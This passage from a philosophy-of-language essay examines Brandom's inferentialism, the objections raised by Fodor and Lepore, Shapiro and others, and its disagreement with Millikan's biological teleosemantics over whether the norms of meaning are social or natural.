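| Move | Ana's record of Ana | Ana's record of Ben | Ben's record of Ana | Ben's record of Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone speaks | none | none | none | S★, T★ |
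| 1. Ana asserts D | D★ | none | D★, C★ | S★, T★ |
| 2. Ben challenges her by asserting S | D | S | D, C | S★, T★ |
| 3. Ben gives T as his reason | D | S★, T★ | D, C | S★, T★ |
| 4. Ana withdraws D | none | S★, T★ | none | S★, T★ |
| 5. Ana asserts S on Ben's word | S★ | S★, T★ | S★ | S★, T★ |

After the first move, Ben gives Ana a star by default, even though he thinks she is wrong. In Ana's view, Ben may now rely on D, but he has not committed himself to it, so his column stays empty. After his challenge, she has two incompatible claims and no reason to prefer either, so she leaves both without a star. Ben already has a reason for S, so he keeps his star for it. When Ana withdraws D, C also disappears from Ben's record, because it was there only as a consequence of D. She had to withdraw D before she could be entitled to S, because adding S while keeping D would have left her entitled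 to neither.

The star beside C is odd because Ben counts Ana as entitled to say that Carl is a doctor, although she has no idea who Carl is. MacFarlane makes the same point about Hesperus and Phosphorus, two names for Venus. A scorekeeper who knows that both names refer to one planet must count anyone entitled to call Phosphorus bright as entitled to call Hesperus bright, even someone who thinks the names refer to different bodies. Brandom could accept this, because each record reflects its keeper's own beliefs. But being entitled to a claim would then be rather different from having evidence for it.

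MacFarlane also notes that the records do not show why anyone said anything. If Tom calls an apple ripe and someone challenges him, he can regain his entitlement by saying that it is a red Winesap, even if he never based one claim on the other. So although Brandom likes to say that inferring is a kind of doing, the activity that matters in his game is scorekeeping, and the act of drawing a conclusion has no official place in it.

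This leads MacFarlane to a more serious question about what a person committed to a claim is committed to *do*. She cannot be committed to asserting all its consequences, since there are infinitely many. If she is committed to defending her entitlement to the commitment, the explanation is circular. Brandom compares commitments to strikes in baseball, and MacFarlane takes this to mean that we understand them by learning how they affect the rest of the game. But Donald Davidson, who built his theory of meaning on truth, similarly thought that we understand truth through its place in a larger theory of rational behaviour. If MacFarlane is right, explaining meaning by use is not by itself a reason to start from inference rather than truth.

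### From inference to aboutness

Brandom still has to explain how claims come to be about things. He starts with sentences, because only a sentence can be a premise or a conclusion. Many other theories start with the relation between a name and its bearer and build up to sentences.

Brandom's first tool is substitution. Because Ben accepts that the man at the door is Carl, he is willing to infer "Carl is a doctor" from "the man at the door is a doctor", and the reverse. With predicates, the inference may run in only one direction. We can infer "Carl moves" from "Carl walks", but not the reverse. Singular terms, such as names and descriptions of particular things, are the expressions whose general substitution inferences always run in both directions. Brandom uses this pattern to explain, in terms of inference, what it is for an expression to purport to pick out an object.

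In *Brandom's Burdens*, Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore (2001) propose a counterexample to Brandom's definition of singular terms. "Father was at Magdalen" implies "Father was at Oxford" but not the other way round, although "Magdalen" and "Oxford" are both names. Brandom replies that the one-way relation would have to hold for every predicate. It doesn't, because "Peter has never set foot in Magdalen" does not imply that he has never set foot in Oxford. In *Brandom Beleaguered*, Fodor and Lepore (2007) answer that there are infinitely many predicates, so nobody could finish the test. But Brandom needs a definition of singular terms, not a procedure for finding them, and a definition can be correct even if nobody can check every case.

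The second tool is anaphora, in which a pronoun takes its reference from an earlier expression. If Ana points and says "that man is a doctor", Ben cannot reliably continue her reasoning by repeating "that man", because he may be pointing at someone else. He needs a word such as "he", which refers to whomever Ana was talking about. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom argues that pointing words would be useless in reasoning without expressions of this kind. Chains of these expressions let people keep talking about the same man even if they describe him differently and don't know his name.

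The third tool is the way people report what others say. After Ana's first move, Ben could tell a friend either of two things:

- "Ana claims that the man at the door is a doctor."
- "Ana claims of Carl that he is a doctor."

Philosophers call the first kind of report de dicto, because it keeps to what the speaker would accept as her own claim. They call the second de re, because it specifies the thing the claim is about. Ana would not describe her claim as one about Carl. Ben attributes the claim to her, but he takes responsibility for identifying the man as Carl. Brandom thinks words like "of" and "about" express this difference between the claimer's perspective and the ascriber's.

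Both reports have practical uses. In one of Brandom's examples, a hunter mistakes a horse for a deer. To predict what he will try to do, we need to know that he believes *that* the animal is a deer. To predict what he is likely to hit, we need to know that he believes *of a horse* that it is a deer.

Fodor and Lepore allow that this may be right about what people are doing when they make such reports, but deny that it explains what makes the reports true. If Ana's claim is about Carl, and Carl is the tallest man in the street, then her claim is about the tallest man in the street, even if Ben would deny it. If we say instead that Ben *should* accept every true description of Carl, we set a standard that only an omniscient being could meet. Brandom's later paper suggests a reply. A person who calls a coin copper is answerable to facts about copper that she may not know, and in the same way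 the correctness of a de re report can depend on identities that nobody has discovered. The reply is fair, but it relies on the difference between what people accept and what is the case.

### Is truth just what we are entitled to assert?

A theory that explains meaning by the rules for making assertions may seem unable to distinguish claims about the world from claims about the speaker's own position. Suppose that the meaning of "the swatch is red" consists in the conditions under which someone may properly assert it. Whenever I may assert this, I may also assert "I can now properly claim that the swatch is red". The two sentences should then mean the same, but one is about a piece of cloth and the other is about me. Wright (2010), in *Assertibilist Truth and Objective Content*, asks whether such a theory can provide for claims that do not describe the speaker's own situation or attitudes,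 and calls this the objectivity question.

Some philosophers answer by identifying truth with what people could assert under ideal conditions. Brandom considers this hopeless, because he thinks that nobody can say which conditions are ideal without already relying on the notion of truth. He instead compares what the two claims rule out:

| Other claim | Rules out "the swatch is red"? | Rules out "I am entitled to claim that the swatch is red"? |
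|---|---|---|
| Rational beings never evolved. | No | Yes |
| There is no swatch, but my optic nerve is reacting just as if there were a red one. | Yes | No |

The swatch could have been red in a world without anyone to talk about it, and I could have excellent evidence that it is red when there is no swatch at all. The claim that the swatch is red and the claim that I have excellent evidence for it are therefore incompatible with different things, so they have different contents. The same test distinguishes "*p*" from "I am committed to *p*" and from any other claim about who is committed or entitled to what. The test doesn't use the notion of truth, because Brandom has already defined incompatibility in terms of commitment and entitlement.

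His other example compares "I will write a book about Hegel" with "I foresee that I will write a book about Hegel". We could use "foresee" so that anyone initially entitled to one claim is also entitled to the other. But "I will die in the next ten minutes" rules out only the first. Brandom adds, following Wright, that the entitlements can match only initially, because once scorekeepers take incompatible commitments into account, a speaker can be entitled to one claim but not the other.

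This is a good argument against equating truth with justified assertion. Fodor and Lepore object that it begs the question, because two statements are incompatible if they cannot both be true, and entitlement is irrelevant. Brandom can accept that incompatible statements cannot both be true. They disagree about which notion explains the other, and the swatch example does not settle that.

The argument shows that a claim about a swatch is not *about* anyone's attitudes, but it doesn't explain how the incompatibilities themselves could be correct independently of what everyone accepts. Shapiro (2004), in *Brandom on the Normativity of Meaning*, grants the first point but thinks Brandom never establishes this second kind of objectivity. Brandom ends up appealing to how people *ought* to keep score, not to how they actually do, so here too he explains norms by further norms.

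### Do words apply to things before they enter into inferences?

Fodor and Lepore mainly object that Brandom has the order of explanation backwards. They think words are about things first, and sentences get their content from words. Having the concept *dog* involves inferring that dogs are animals, but it also involves being able to apply the concept to dogs. Fodor and Lepore write that in Brandom's theory this application "more or less drops out".

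This objection would be decisive against hyper-inferentialism, but strong inferentialism includes the ability to recognise red things, and Brandom says that the causal and inferential sides of an empirical concept are equally essential. Fodor and Lepore's 2007 rejoinder is harder to answer. They point out that someone who says "lightning" when there is a flash has not necessarily *applied* the word to the flash. If applying a word to something just means using it to refer to that thing, Brandom has assumed the relation he set out to explain.

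Brandom's best reply is that the utterance counts as applying the word because of what it commits the speaker to. This may also help explain which link in the causal chain a report is about. The chain leading to Ana's report includes light and the nerves of her eye, but what follows from "that is red" concerns the surface of an object, not the state of her retina. Brandom still has to say that scorekeepers are right to draw these consequences, so he avoids assuming reference only by assuming norms.

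Brandom also has to say which inferences determine a word's content. Philosophers who rely on inferential role usually choose those that are good because of meaning alone, such as the one from "bachelor" to "unmarried". Brandom can't do this, because he uses inference to explain meaning. But if he includes material inferences, the step from lightning to thunder becomes part of what "lightning" means. Fodor and Lepore reject this result, which they call "the prospect of an analytic meteorology".

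Brandom thinks there are two possible answers to the question of which inferences determine meaning. Sellars counted those that would still hold in other circumstances. The inference from being copper to melting at 1083.4°C helps determine what "copper" means, because the coin in my pocket would melt at that temperature if it were copper. Even if all the coins in my pocket happen to be copper, the inference from being in my pocket to being copper does not count, because a nickel would not be copper if I put it there. On this view, we change our concepts whenever we discover a law of nature. Fodor and Lepore find this absurd, since whoever discovered the specific gravity of water surely discovered something about water, not about some newly defined substance. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom adopts the other answer, W. V. O. Quine's, which is to count all good inferences.

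If all the inferences involving a word count towards its meaning, people who disagree about anything may seem to mean different things by their words. The physicist Ernest Rutherford thought that electrons orbit the nucleus. If that belief was part of what he meant by "electron", it is not obvious how anyone today can disagree with him. Whiting explains in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription* that Brandom tries to solve this problem without separating truths of meaning from other truths. On Brandom's account, understanding Rutherford requires being able to work out what follows from his remark given his beliefs and what follows from it given ours, rather than having the same thing in mind as he did. De re reports let us do this by saying what he believed *of electrons*. Brandom compares the result to Fred Astaire and Ginger Rogers, who share a dance although each takes different steps.

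He adds that two people can be bound by the same concept without agreeing about what follows from it, just as two players can be bound by the rules of a game that neither knows completely. This explains how they can disagree about the same subject. But it makes ordinary understanding depend on norms that may go well beyond what either person knows.

### Can inferential content explain new sentences?

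People constantly understand sentences they have never heard before. The usual explanation is that language is compositional, which means that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they are put together. Fodor and Lepore argue that inferential roles do not combine in this way. If you happen to think that brown cows are dangerous, then "brown cow" has an inferential connection with "dangerous" that does not seem to come from "brown" or from "cow". McCullagh denies that inferential-role theories have this problem, whether or not Fodor and Lepore's strong requirement is justified.

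Brandom's own reply starts with sentences people have already learned to use. We can work out what each part of a sentence contributes by seeing which substitutions preserve good inferences. We can then combine familiar parts in new ways, which is how the method explains our understanding of new sentences. Brandom compares this to explaining the behavior of solids and liquids by their molecules, and only later explaining the molecules by their atoms.

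Brandom concedes that the parts of a sentence do not determine everything that follows from it. An apple is not red just because it is ripe, or just because it is a Macintosh, but a ripe Macintosh is red. We could not learn this from the separate words alone. Brandom concludes that languages are compositional for substitution inferences, but that we may have to look at apples to find out what else follows from a sentence about them.

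Fodor and Lepore reply that speakers investigate the world to find out which sentences are *true*, not what they mean. Every speaker of English knows that "apples are red" means that apples are red. This seems to me their strongest objection to counting every good inference as part of content. Sellars's narrower selection of inferences would not help, because it also includes the inference about ripe Macintoshes, which would hold of apples that nobody ever grows. Brandom can say that speakers know enough to begin using a new sentence, even if they do not know everything it commits them to. But then he needs to distinguish knowing what a sentence means from knowing all that follows from it, and compositionality was supposed to explain that everyday knowledge of meaning.

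### Shapiro's deflationist objection

Lionel Shapiro uses Brandom's deflationism about truth against the rest of his theory. As a deflationist, Brandom does not think truth has an underlying nature for a theory to uncover. Shapiro's example is a Czech sentence which says that some apples are wormy. The sentence is true because it says this and some apples are wormy. A deflationist thinks that a theory of content need not provide a deeper explanation.

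Shapiro argues that the same should hold for inference. Suppose someone infers "The apple in the box is red" from "The apple in the box is a ripe Winesap." We can explain why this inference is good by saying what the two sentences mean and adding that ripe Winesaps are red. Brandom thinks that the first sentence, "The apple in the box is a ripe Winesap," has its meaning partly *because* anyone who asserts it is committed to the apple's being red. Shapiro thinks it more natural to say that the speaker has this commitment because of what the sentence means, together with a fact about apples. If Shapiro is right, Brandom loses an important reason for explaining meaning in terms of inferential norms, because good inferences pose no special problem for these norms to solve.

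One possible reply draws on Brandom's distinction between reductive and expressive inferentialism. A reductive inferentialist holds that states could first have inferential roles without representing anything, and that representation is then built out of these roles. Brandom rejects this and says that there is no inference without reference. As an expressive inferentialist, he claims only that we can describe, in purely inferential terms, conditions sufficient for having both kinds of content. He does not have to say that a speaker's commitments exist before her words mean anything. Shapiro's account of the apple inference also does not explain how the sentence came to mean what it does.

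The reply defends Brandom against the charge of putting things in the wrong order, but it seems to conflict with his claim that social practices *confer* content on sentences. That sounds like more than a claim about how to describe sentences that already have content. Shapiro accepts much of Brandom's account of what we are doing when we take someone to mean something, such as holding her to the consequences of her claim and treating her word as a reason, but he rejects the further claim that meaning consists in being subject to such norms. He leaves open what, if anything, meaning does consist in, and one option he lists is a conceptual role that a naturalist could describe without using norms.

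## What exactly do Brandom and Millikan disagree about?

In her essay on Sellars, Brandom and herself, which first appeared in English in 2005, Millikan agrees with Brandom that the standards for using a concept go beyond anyone's dispositions to use it or to correct other people. She therefore does not try to manage without norms, as a naturalist who distrusts Brandom's norms might try to do by describing only the inferences that speakers are disposed to make. She also agrees that nothing represents unless something uses it. If the cracks in a rock happened to match the coastline of Norway, they would not be a map of Norway on either view, because nobody and nothing uses them to find the way. Millikan considers this a very deep point in common, which separates the two of them from other current writers on language and thought.

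Brandom notes that he and Millikan also both reject what she calls meaning rationalism, the idea that the contents of our thoughts are transparent to us. Brandom holds that a person who calls a coin copper takes on commitments she may know nothing about. According to Millikan, the content of a thought depends on a history of selection, which the thinker cannot discover by reflection.

### The source of norms and the kind of content

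In *Teleo-Inferentialism*, Hlobil (2022) distinguishes two disagreements between Brandom and Millikan. One is about where the norms come from. Brandom traces them to social practice, and Millikan to natural functions, including those that arise through learning. The other is about which kind of content a theory should explain first. Brandom is mainly interested in what Hlobil calls cognitive role, which determines whether a person's beliefs are coherent, what follows from them and what reasons she has for them. Millikan is mainly interested in how thoughts map onto parts of the world.

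Hlobil summarises her account of this mapping in general terms. An item *r* represents a part of the world *x* when:

- some system uses *r* to guide its activity, and the system can work properly only if *r* belongs to a larger set of representations, *R*, whose structure corresponds to that of a larger part of the world, *X*;
- *r* maps onto *x* under this correspondence.

Mathematicians call a correspondence that preserves structure a homomorphism. On a town map, for example, if the dot for the church lies between the dots for the school and the station, the church itself lies between the school and the station.

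Since a theorist can answer the two questions independently, there are four possible positions:

| Source of the norms | Content as role in reasoning | Content as mapping onto the world |
|---|---|---|
| Social practice | Brandom | A position Hlobil leaves aside |
| Natural function | Hlobil's own theory | Millikan |

We therefore cannot establish that the norms of thought are biological by arguing that thoughts map the world, or that they are social by arguing that content depends on inference.

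The disagreement about kinds of content has narrowed since Millikan's first book. In 1984, as Hlobil quotes her, she wrote that the intentionality of a belief has "nothing whatever to do with its role in inference". She held that a belief was about something because it had to map onto that thing to do its job in the normal way, whatever that job was. In the 2005 essay she describes inference as a central way people use their beliefs and desires, and says the content of these states depends partly on patterns of inference. She adds that the patterns must also fit the content, and calls these two sides of the same coin.

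The two statements are hard to reconcile as Millikan words them. Perhaps she means that inference is one of the uses for which a belief has to map the world, not a second source of content. But even on that reading, someone who ignored how a belief figures in reasoning would miss part of what determines its content. Brandom says that there is no inference without reference. So here they differ mostly about where to begin, and their disagreement about the source of norms matters more.

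Millikan traces the disagreement to a flaw in Sellars's account of rules. As she reads him, accepting a rule of language just means being disposed to make certain moves and to penalise others for making different ones. She and Brandom both think this is inadequate, but they replaced it with different accounts. O'Shea (2012), in *Prospects for a Stereoscopic Vision of our Thinking Nature*, argues that she misreads Sellars. Sellars thought an anthropologist could explain a great deal by describing a community's patterns of speech and training without taking part. But he also thought people who follow rules criticise one another by standards that such a description does not express. In O'Shea's view, Sellars would have handled the problem with dispositions from inside the practice, much as Brandom does.

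Millikan does not always present herself as the more faithful heir to Sellars. In *Reply to Alison Springle*, she recalls that after talking with him she was quite sure he had come to believe what later became Brandom's inferentialism.

### A norm without an "ought"

Sellars liked to say that the rules of language are fraught with "ought", but Millikan thinks a norm can simply be a measure from which the facts may depart, as an average is. Another such measure is what a thing was selected to do, whether by natural selection, learning or social transmission. To say that something has not fulfilled its natural purpose is to state a fact about it. A speaker who departs from the uses that kept a word in circulation breaks no prohibition, and her new use may even turn out better.

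The comparison with averages does little to explain why a false belief is a mistake, because a woman can be taller than average without having made a mistake. The idea of a purpose helps more, because a heart that stops has failed to serve its purpose, even though nobody blames it.

Millikan holds that conventions carry real requirements only when people add them. Decorating for Christmas in red and green is a convention, but nobody has to do it. Driving on a particular side of the road is also a convention, but one that people have to follow. Speaking as one's neighbours do is mostly a practical matter, because it is how one gets certain things done there.

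Brandom can reply that belief is different from Christmas decorations. Someone who learns that her decorations are unusual may keep them anyway. If she learns that a belief of hers is false, she can't go on believing it, because believing it committed her to things being that way. On his view this commitment is part of judging, so it can't be an addition to judgements that already have content.

On Millikan's account, people give up false beliefs because creatures need accurate maps and have developed ways of discarding bad ones. Whether this leaves anything out depends on whether the woman also *ought* to give up her belief, where this obligation is part of the belief's having content at all. Fodor, Glüer and Wikforss would say that there is no such obligation. Brandom's reply persuades only those who already accept his description of judgement, but Millikan's plain norms don't refute that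 description either.

### Can everyone be wrong about checkmate?

Millikan next argues that Brandom's favourite comparison, between language and games, conflicts with a point he makes himself. If everyone counts a certain move in chess as checkmate, or a certain shot in basketball as two points, it makes no sense to suppose that they are all wrong, but everyone could be wrong about whether the sun will collapse. Brandom insists on this difference when he contrasts concepts with greeting gestures. Millikan wonders why he still talks of games and scores, since the metaphor hides the difference he wants to explain.

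Chess allows more error than she suggests. Two players and a roomful of spectators may all believe that a king is in checkmate when in fact it can capture the piece attacking it. They are wrong by the rules they themselves accept. But people can't all be wrong about the rules themselves, because if everyone agreed that a king could move two squares, it could.

This helps Brandom, but not enough. He needs people to be able to make mistakes about what follows from calling something copper, not just about whether a particular coin is copper. In a game, that would be like all the players being wrong about the rules. His scorekeepers also differ from ordinary ones because each keeps a separate record and none is official. The correct score is the one they *ought* to keep, and nothing in the idea of a game explains how that could differ from every score anyone does keep. Millikan is right that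 the explanation must come from somewhere else. But Brandom could give up the word "scorekeeping" and keep his theory, so her objection is mainly to how he presents it.

### The bee's dance

Millikan's own model is the dance of the honey bee, another of Sellars's comparisons. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and dances. The angle of the dance corresponds to the direction of the nectar relative to the sun, and the duration of one part corresponds to the distance. Other bees follow the dance and fly to the nectar. The dance helps bees survive by getting them to nectar, and it can do this because it corresponds to the nectar's location by a constant rule. If a bee dances at the wrong angle, the others find no nectar, and the dance is incorrect by that rule even if no bee judges it so.

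The bees' dance looks like a counterexample to Brandom's claim that norms enter the world when creatures treat one another's acts as correct or incorrect. He can narrow the claim, since he already accepts that hearts have functions nobody gave them. His 2001 paper says that there were no *commitments and entitlements* until creatures began to take one another to be committed and entitled, and the dance doesn't seem to involve either.

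He can also deny that the dance says anything. In an interview published as *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI, to the Classical Principle of Explosion* (Frápolli and Wischin 2019), Brandom discusses Wittgenstein's imagined language in which a builder calls "slab" and an assistant brings one. Brandom considers this a vocal game but not really a verbal one. The assistant responds properly to a sound, but an order has to *say* what the hearer should do. He thinks that nobody can order someone to shut the door unless they can also claim that the door is shut. In the same interview he accepts that some non-human animals follow norms, and credits the psychologist Michael Tomasello with showing this for some primates. But he sees no evidence that they track commitments and entitlements separately, and he thinks there is a sharp line between creatures that do and creatures that don't.

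By this test the dance is a signal with a proper response, not a claim, because no bee asks another for its reasons or cites one dance as evidence against another. This reply protects Brandom's account of claims but weakens his argument for it. He concluded that correctness comes from social practice by ruling out other sources, such as explicit rules, regularities and dispositions. The standard for the bees' dance comes from none of these, and it concerns a place in the world. So the possibility of error alone no longer shows that a norm is social, and Brandom has to rely on the special structure of claims instead.

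Millikan also distinguishes bees' dances from beliefs. A dance at once reports where the nectar is and directs other bees to it. She calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories, and thinks they also guide many of our automatic movements, such as regaining our balance. But people also collect facts before they have a use for them, and later combine them with their aims in practical inference. She and Brandom both treat inference as a large part of what distinguishes human thought from the signals of bees. But for Millikan, inference is something a thinker does with her own maps, and it need not involve being answerable to anyone.

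### Robinson Crusoe's concepts

Millikan points out that a bee that danced correctly could follow its own dance back to the nectar. She thinks concepts also have benefits that don't depend on cooperation. If learning a language is learning to think, then having learned one will be useful to Robinson Crusoe on his island, with or without Friday. She concludes that there must be standards for good concepts that apply to a person alone, and that dealing with nature can show whether a concept meets them.

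Brandom can accept that Crusoe's concepts are useful to him. Crusoe's words can keep the content they had in England, just as a castaway can still be married and owe money when nobody is there to hold him to either. Brandom's claim that only communities have original intentionality is about where content comes from, and does not require other people to be present whenever someone thinks.

A concept that Crusoe forms on the island is a harder case. Suppose he finds two kinds of berry that nobody in England has ever seen, and takes them for one kind. The first kind feeds him and the second makes him ill, so he learns to tell them apart. Brandom can say that Crusoe forms the new concept using abilities he learned from others, and that other people could assess it if they came to the island. But their verdicts would add little, because Crusoe has already found his mistake by getting ill.

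On the other hand, usefulness is only a rough guide to truth. If Crusoe falsely believed that an angry spirit guarded the bad berries, he would leave them alone and stay healthy. So whether a belief helps him get by on the island cannot be the only standard for whether it is true.

The theories differ most clearly about someone who has never belonged to a community. Brandom must deny that such a person has concepts, but Millikan doesn't have to. In her reply to Springle, she says she is no longer sure of any argument that declarative thought cannot come before language, although she calls language enormously helpful.

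### Agreement with oneself

When perception guides action directly, mistakes tend to show up quickly. The eyes and the hand must use the same rule of correspondence, or the coffee cup will not reach the mouth. But people store many beliefs, infer further beliefs from them, and may not act on any of these for years, so something else has to separate good ways of forming beliefs from bad ones. Millikan reads Wittgenstein as saying that agreement with other people does this, but she proposes that agreement with oneself does it in the first instance.

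For Millikan, the judgements have to come from different senses, positions or lines of inference, not from repeating the same judgement. Crusoe might look into a pool and judge that it is shallow, then push a stick into it, and then wade in. Water bends light, which makes the pool look shallower than it is but doesn't affect how far the stick goes in. If his methods give the same result, this is good evidence that he is tracking a single objective thing, the depth of the pool. If they keep giving different results, something is wrong with one of the methods or with his concept of depth.

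Wittgenstein compared checking a memory against itself to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. Millikan's thinker is more like someone who reads several papers with different reporters. This partly answers the worry that whatever seems right to a lone thinker will be right. What looks right to Crusoe may turn out wrong when he uses the stick, and he can't choose the result. Adding up the same numbers twice is a weaker check, because a person may make the same mistake both times.

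Brandom could ask what makes two of Crusoe's judgements conflict. "The pool is shallow" and "the pool is deep" conflict only for someone who treats them as incompatible, and incompatibility is one of the relations Brandom uses to explain content. A creature that did not treat them this way would have two readings and no reason to reconsider either. This seems right, and it supports Brandom's view that a judgement's content depends on its role in reasoning. But the example doesn't require a second person, so it doesn't support his view that norms come from social practice.

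Millikan treats agreement with others as a form of agreement with oneself. Two children who each say "that biscuit is mine" about the same biscuit are using the same words but disagreeing. To find out whether I agree with someone, I have to turn her words into a belief of my own and compare it with what I already believe. Millikan thinks I do much the same with information from my eyes and ears.

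Brandom's scorekeepers do something similar when they work out what a remark commits its speaker to, both from her point of view and from their own. But he would object to treating a speaker as one more instrument. I may recalibrate a thermometer or throw it away if I think its reading is wrong, but a person who disagrees with me can ask for my reasons, and on Brandom's account I lose my entitlement to my claim if I have none to give.

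### How social is Millikan's account?

Millikan concedes much to the social side. We acquire the vast majority of our concepts through public language, and she thinks most of them could not, even in principle, have been developed by one person alone. To test whether they correspond to anything objective, we need information from places and times that no single person can occupy. Her example is concepts of past events. Crusoe can measure a pool in three ways, but to find out about a battle fought before he was born, he needs other people who know about it independently.

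This concession limits the Crusoe argument, which works best for concepts of berries and pools. Crusoe may keep using the concept of a century on his island, but he could not have developed it there, because a lone thinker's checks would not have been enough.

Millikan's account of language is also social. Her definition of proper function covers customs, words and grammatical forms as well as organs. Words and constructions survive when they serve both speaker and hearer often enough, for example by passing on information that both want to share. Both must have a purpose in this, but in her sense even kidneys have purposes, and she does not think that either speaker or hearer must have intentions about the other's beliefs.

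In a footnote to his 2001 paper, Brandom remarks that Millikan begins with concepts from the natural sciences, but that it is much less clear whether she finishes without bringing in social considerations that go well beyond natural history or population biology. If her project requires only a continuous development from biological beginnings, he thinks, the two of them may differ less than it first appears.

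Brandom is right that Millikan's account needs other people, but it needs them as sources of information and partners in cooperation. She can describe both roles without saying that anyone holds anyone else responsible. Brandom thinks people create commitments by holding one another responsible. So they could agree about how many of our concepts we owe to other people and still disagree about the source of norms.

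There are also two issues within the disagreement about the source. Brandom distinguishes whether a theory explains conceptual norms socially or by their development over time from whether it reduces them to something that the natural sciences can describe. He gives an example of each combination:

| | Naturalistic | Non-naturalistic |
|---|---|---|
| Social | Crispin Wright | Wittgenstein |
| Developmental | Millikan | Hegel |

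Brandom also doubts that social and developmental explanations exclude each other, and says that Hegel interests him because Hegel combined them. Brandom's common-law judges, who decide new cases by reinterpreting old ones, take part in a practice that is both social and historical. So the second issue may divide him from Millikan more than the first. He thinks that norms are a product of social interaction and that describing them may require a richer vocabulary than the natural sciences have, but he denies that this makes them supernatural.

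O'Shea says that Brandom takes social norms all the way down, while Millikan takes biological norms all the way up. He thinks each resists the other for poor reasons. When a person sees that there is a red cube on the table, she makes a judgement, which has a place in reasoning. On the view O'Shea takes from Sellars, she is also in a sensory state that can represent the cube correctly or incorrectly because of how natural selection shaped her senses. Millikan's theory could explain the sensory state while Brandom's explains the judgement.

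This division of labour would leave the social norms themselves without a natural explanation, and O'Shea calls the task of explaining them unfinished. He finds some encouragement in a passage of *Making It Explicit* where Brandom says that people need no extraordinary abilities to give and ask for reasons, only reliable dispositions to respond to words and things. But Brandom adds that describing those dispositions could not replace interpreting people as following norms. Millikan wants to know what in nature makes that interpretation correct.

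## Why do biological theorists set the social account aside?

Most biological theorists do not argue against the social account. Karen Neander and Peter Schulte's survey of biological theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised 2022) covers Dretske, Millikan, Papineau, Nicholas Shea and Neander's own theory, and then discusses four general objections. Critics say that functions leave content indeterminate, that the theories imply a creature with no evolutionary past has no thoughts, that they imply even bacteria have representations, and that they cannot explain concepts such as democracy. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* add four narrower problems. Neither the survey nor the notes mention Brandom or any rival theory that explains content by social practice.

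The aims that Neander and Schulte set out help to explain biological theorists' silence about the social account. Biological theories try to derive the most basic kind of intentionality from things that are not mental. They usually concern what a state refers to and when it is true, rather than how the thinker understands it. Most are also what Neander and Schulte call real-nature theories, which concern what a thing is rather than how people recognise it. People could recognise water long before anyone knew that it was H2O, and in the same way Bill can tell that Mavis knows it is Tuesday without any idea of what such knowledge consists in. Someone who thinks this will not expect to learn what beliefs are by studying how people attribute them, as Brandom does for much of his book. But this is a reason to set his account aside only if beliefs are like water in this respect. If they are more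 like debts, as Brandom's talk of commitments suggests, they may have no nature beyond the practice of holding people to them.

Two biological theorists do offer arguments. Millikan answered Brandom directly, and Papineau attacked the general type of theory that Brandom holds. In *Normativity and Judgement*, Papineau and Tanney (1999) took opposite sides on whether the norms of thought pose a problem for naturalism, the view that minds are part of the world the natural sciences describe. Papineau begins by naming Brandom, John McDowell and Paul Boghossian as philosophers who think they do. He never discusses scorekeeping, and he mainly has in mind the theories of Michael Dummett and Donald Davidson. But he defines his target as any theory that uses norms of judgement to explain content, which includes Brandom's.

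Brandom is often criticized for leaving norms unexplained, but the critics Hlobil cites, Gideon Rosen, Daniel Whiting and Willem deVries, are not teleosemanticists. Brandom was also reluctant to argue with the biological theorists. In his 2001 paper he calls Millikan's theory a tour de force and declines to compare its merits with those of his own.

### Norms left unexplained

In a passage that Hlobil quotes, deVries writes that Brandom stresses the order of reasons but says "disappointingly little about its relation to the causal or natural order". Millikan starts with animals that breed and signals that helped their ancestors survive, which can be described without the word "ought", whereas Brandom starts with people who already have commitments and entitlements. He explains what makes someone actually entitled to a claim by citing the norms for keeping score, and explains what makes those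 norms binding by citing other norms. A reader who wanted to know how a physical world came to contain meanings therefore still has to ask how it came to contain norms. Some inferentialists have given up norms for this reason. Hlobil mentions Jared Warren, who relies only on dispositions and so has to deal with the problem of error that led Brandom to reject that approach.

Papineau raises his own version of the complaint by asking what makes 1,002 the right answer when someone adds 2 to 1,000. Like Brandom, he rules out the dispositions of the individual and of the community, since both can be wrong. He concludes that anyone who puts norms first will end up treating them as primitive, which he finds unsatisfactory because we would like to understand why such norms should have any force for us. His own answer is that we ought to judge the sum to be 1,002 because that judgment is true, and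 that a biological theory can say what truth is without mentioning norms.

### "Green", "possible" and "ought"

Brandom's main reply, in his 2001 paper, is that the demand for a reduction is illegitimate. He approaches it through two other words, "possible" and "necessary", which philosophers in the empiricist tradition, from Hume to Quine, distrusted. We can see that the cat is on the mat, but what would we look at to see that she might not have been? The American pragmatist C. S. Peirce worried about a diamond that spends its whole existence wrapped in cotton wool. Since it never touches glass, it is unclear what makes it true that it *would* have scratched some. The empiricists held that we must either explain such talk in terms of what actually happens or do without it.

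By the end of the twentieth century, Dretske, Fodor and Millikan were all using talk of possibility and necessity to explain content. Millikan could hardly avoid it, because what a trait was selected for depends on what would have happened if it had had other effects. Brandom asks what made such talk respectable, and rejects two popular answers. The first is that Kripke and others gave "necessarily" a precise meaning, as truth in all possible worlds. But anyone who doubts that talk of possibility makes sense will also doubt that talk of possible worlds does. The second is that the sciences use these notions all the time. A geologist may use them without defending them, but Brandom thinks a philosopher of meaning may not, because part of that philosopher's job is to decide which kinds of talk make sense.

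His own answer comes from Kant and Sellars, and he extends it from possibility to norms:

1. Nobody understands "green" without treating a patch's being green as ruling out its being red. Nobody understands "rigid" without accepting something about what would happen if someone tried to bend the thing.
2. Anyone who can do this already makes, in practice, the distinctions that "possible", "necessary" and "would" express.
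3. So nobody is in a position to find plain description clear and talk of possibility unintelligible. The empiricists' choice assumes that somebody could be.
4. Using "green" also requires telling correct uses and inferences from incorrect ones. Someone who calls a patch green has to accept that it is coloured and may not also call it red.
5. Anyone who can do this already makes, in practice, the distinctions that "ought", "may", "committed" and "entitled" express, even without having those words.
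6. So nobody is in a position to find plain description clear and talk of norms unintelligible. The demand to reduce norms or abandon them is as misplaced as the demand about possibility.

Brandom can also use the argument to diagnose where Kripke's sceptic about addition goes wrong. The sceptic lets you cite your past dispositions, which concern what would happen, but not the fact that you used "plus" correctly. If you may cite that fact, you still face the hard question of how past correct uses bear on new cases, but that question no longer threatens a paradox.

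Brandom admits that he has only sketched the conclusion about ordinary descriptive words, not established it. Even so, the comparison is a problem for biological theorists, because they don't reduce possibility to anything else and so can't object to a notion simply because nobody has reduced it.

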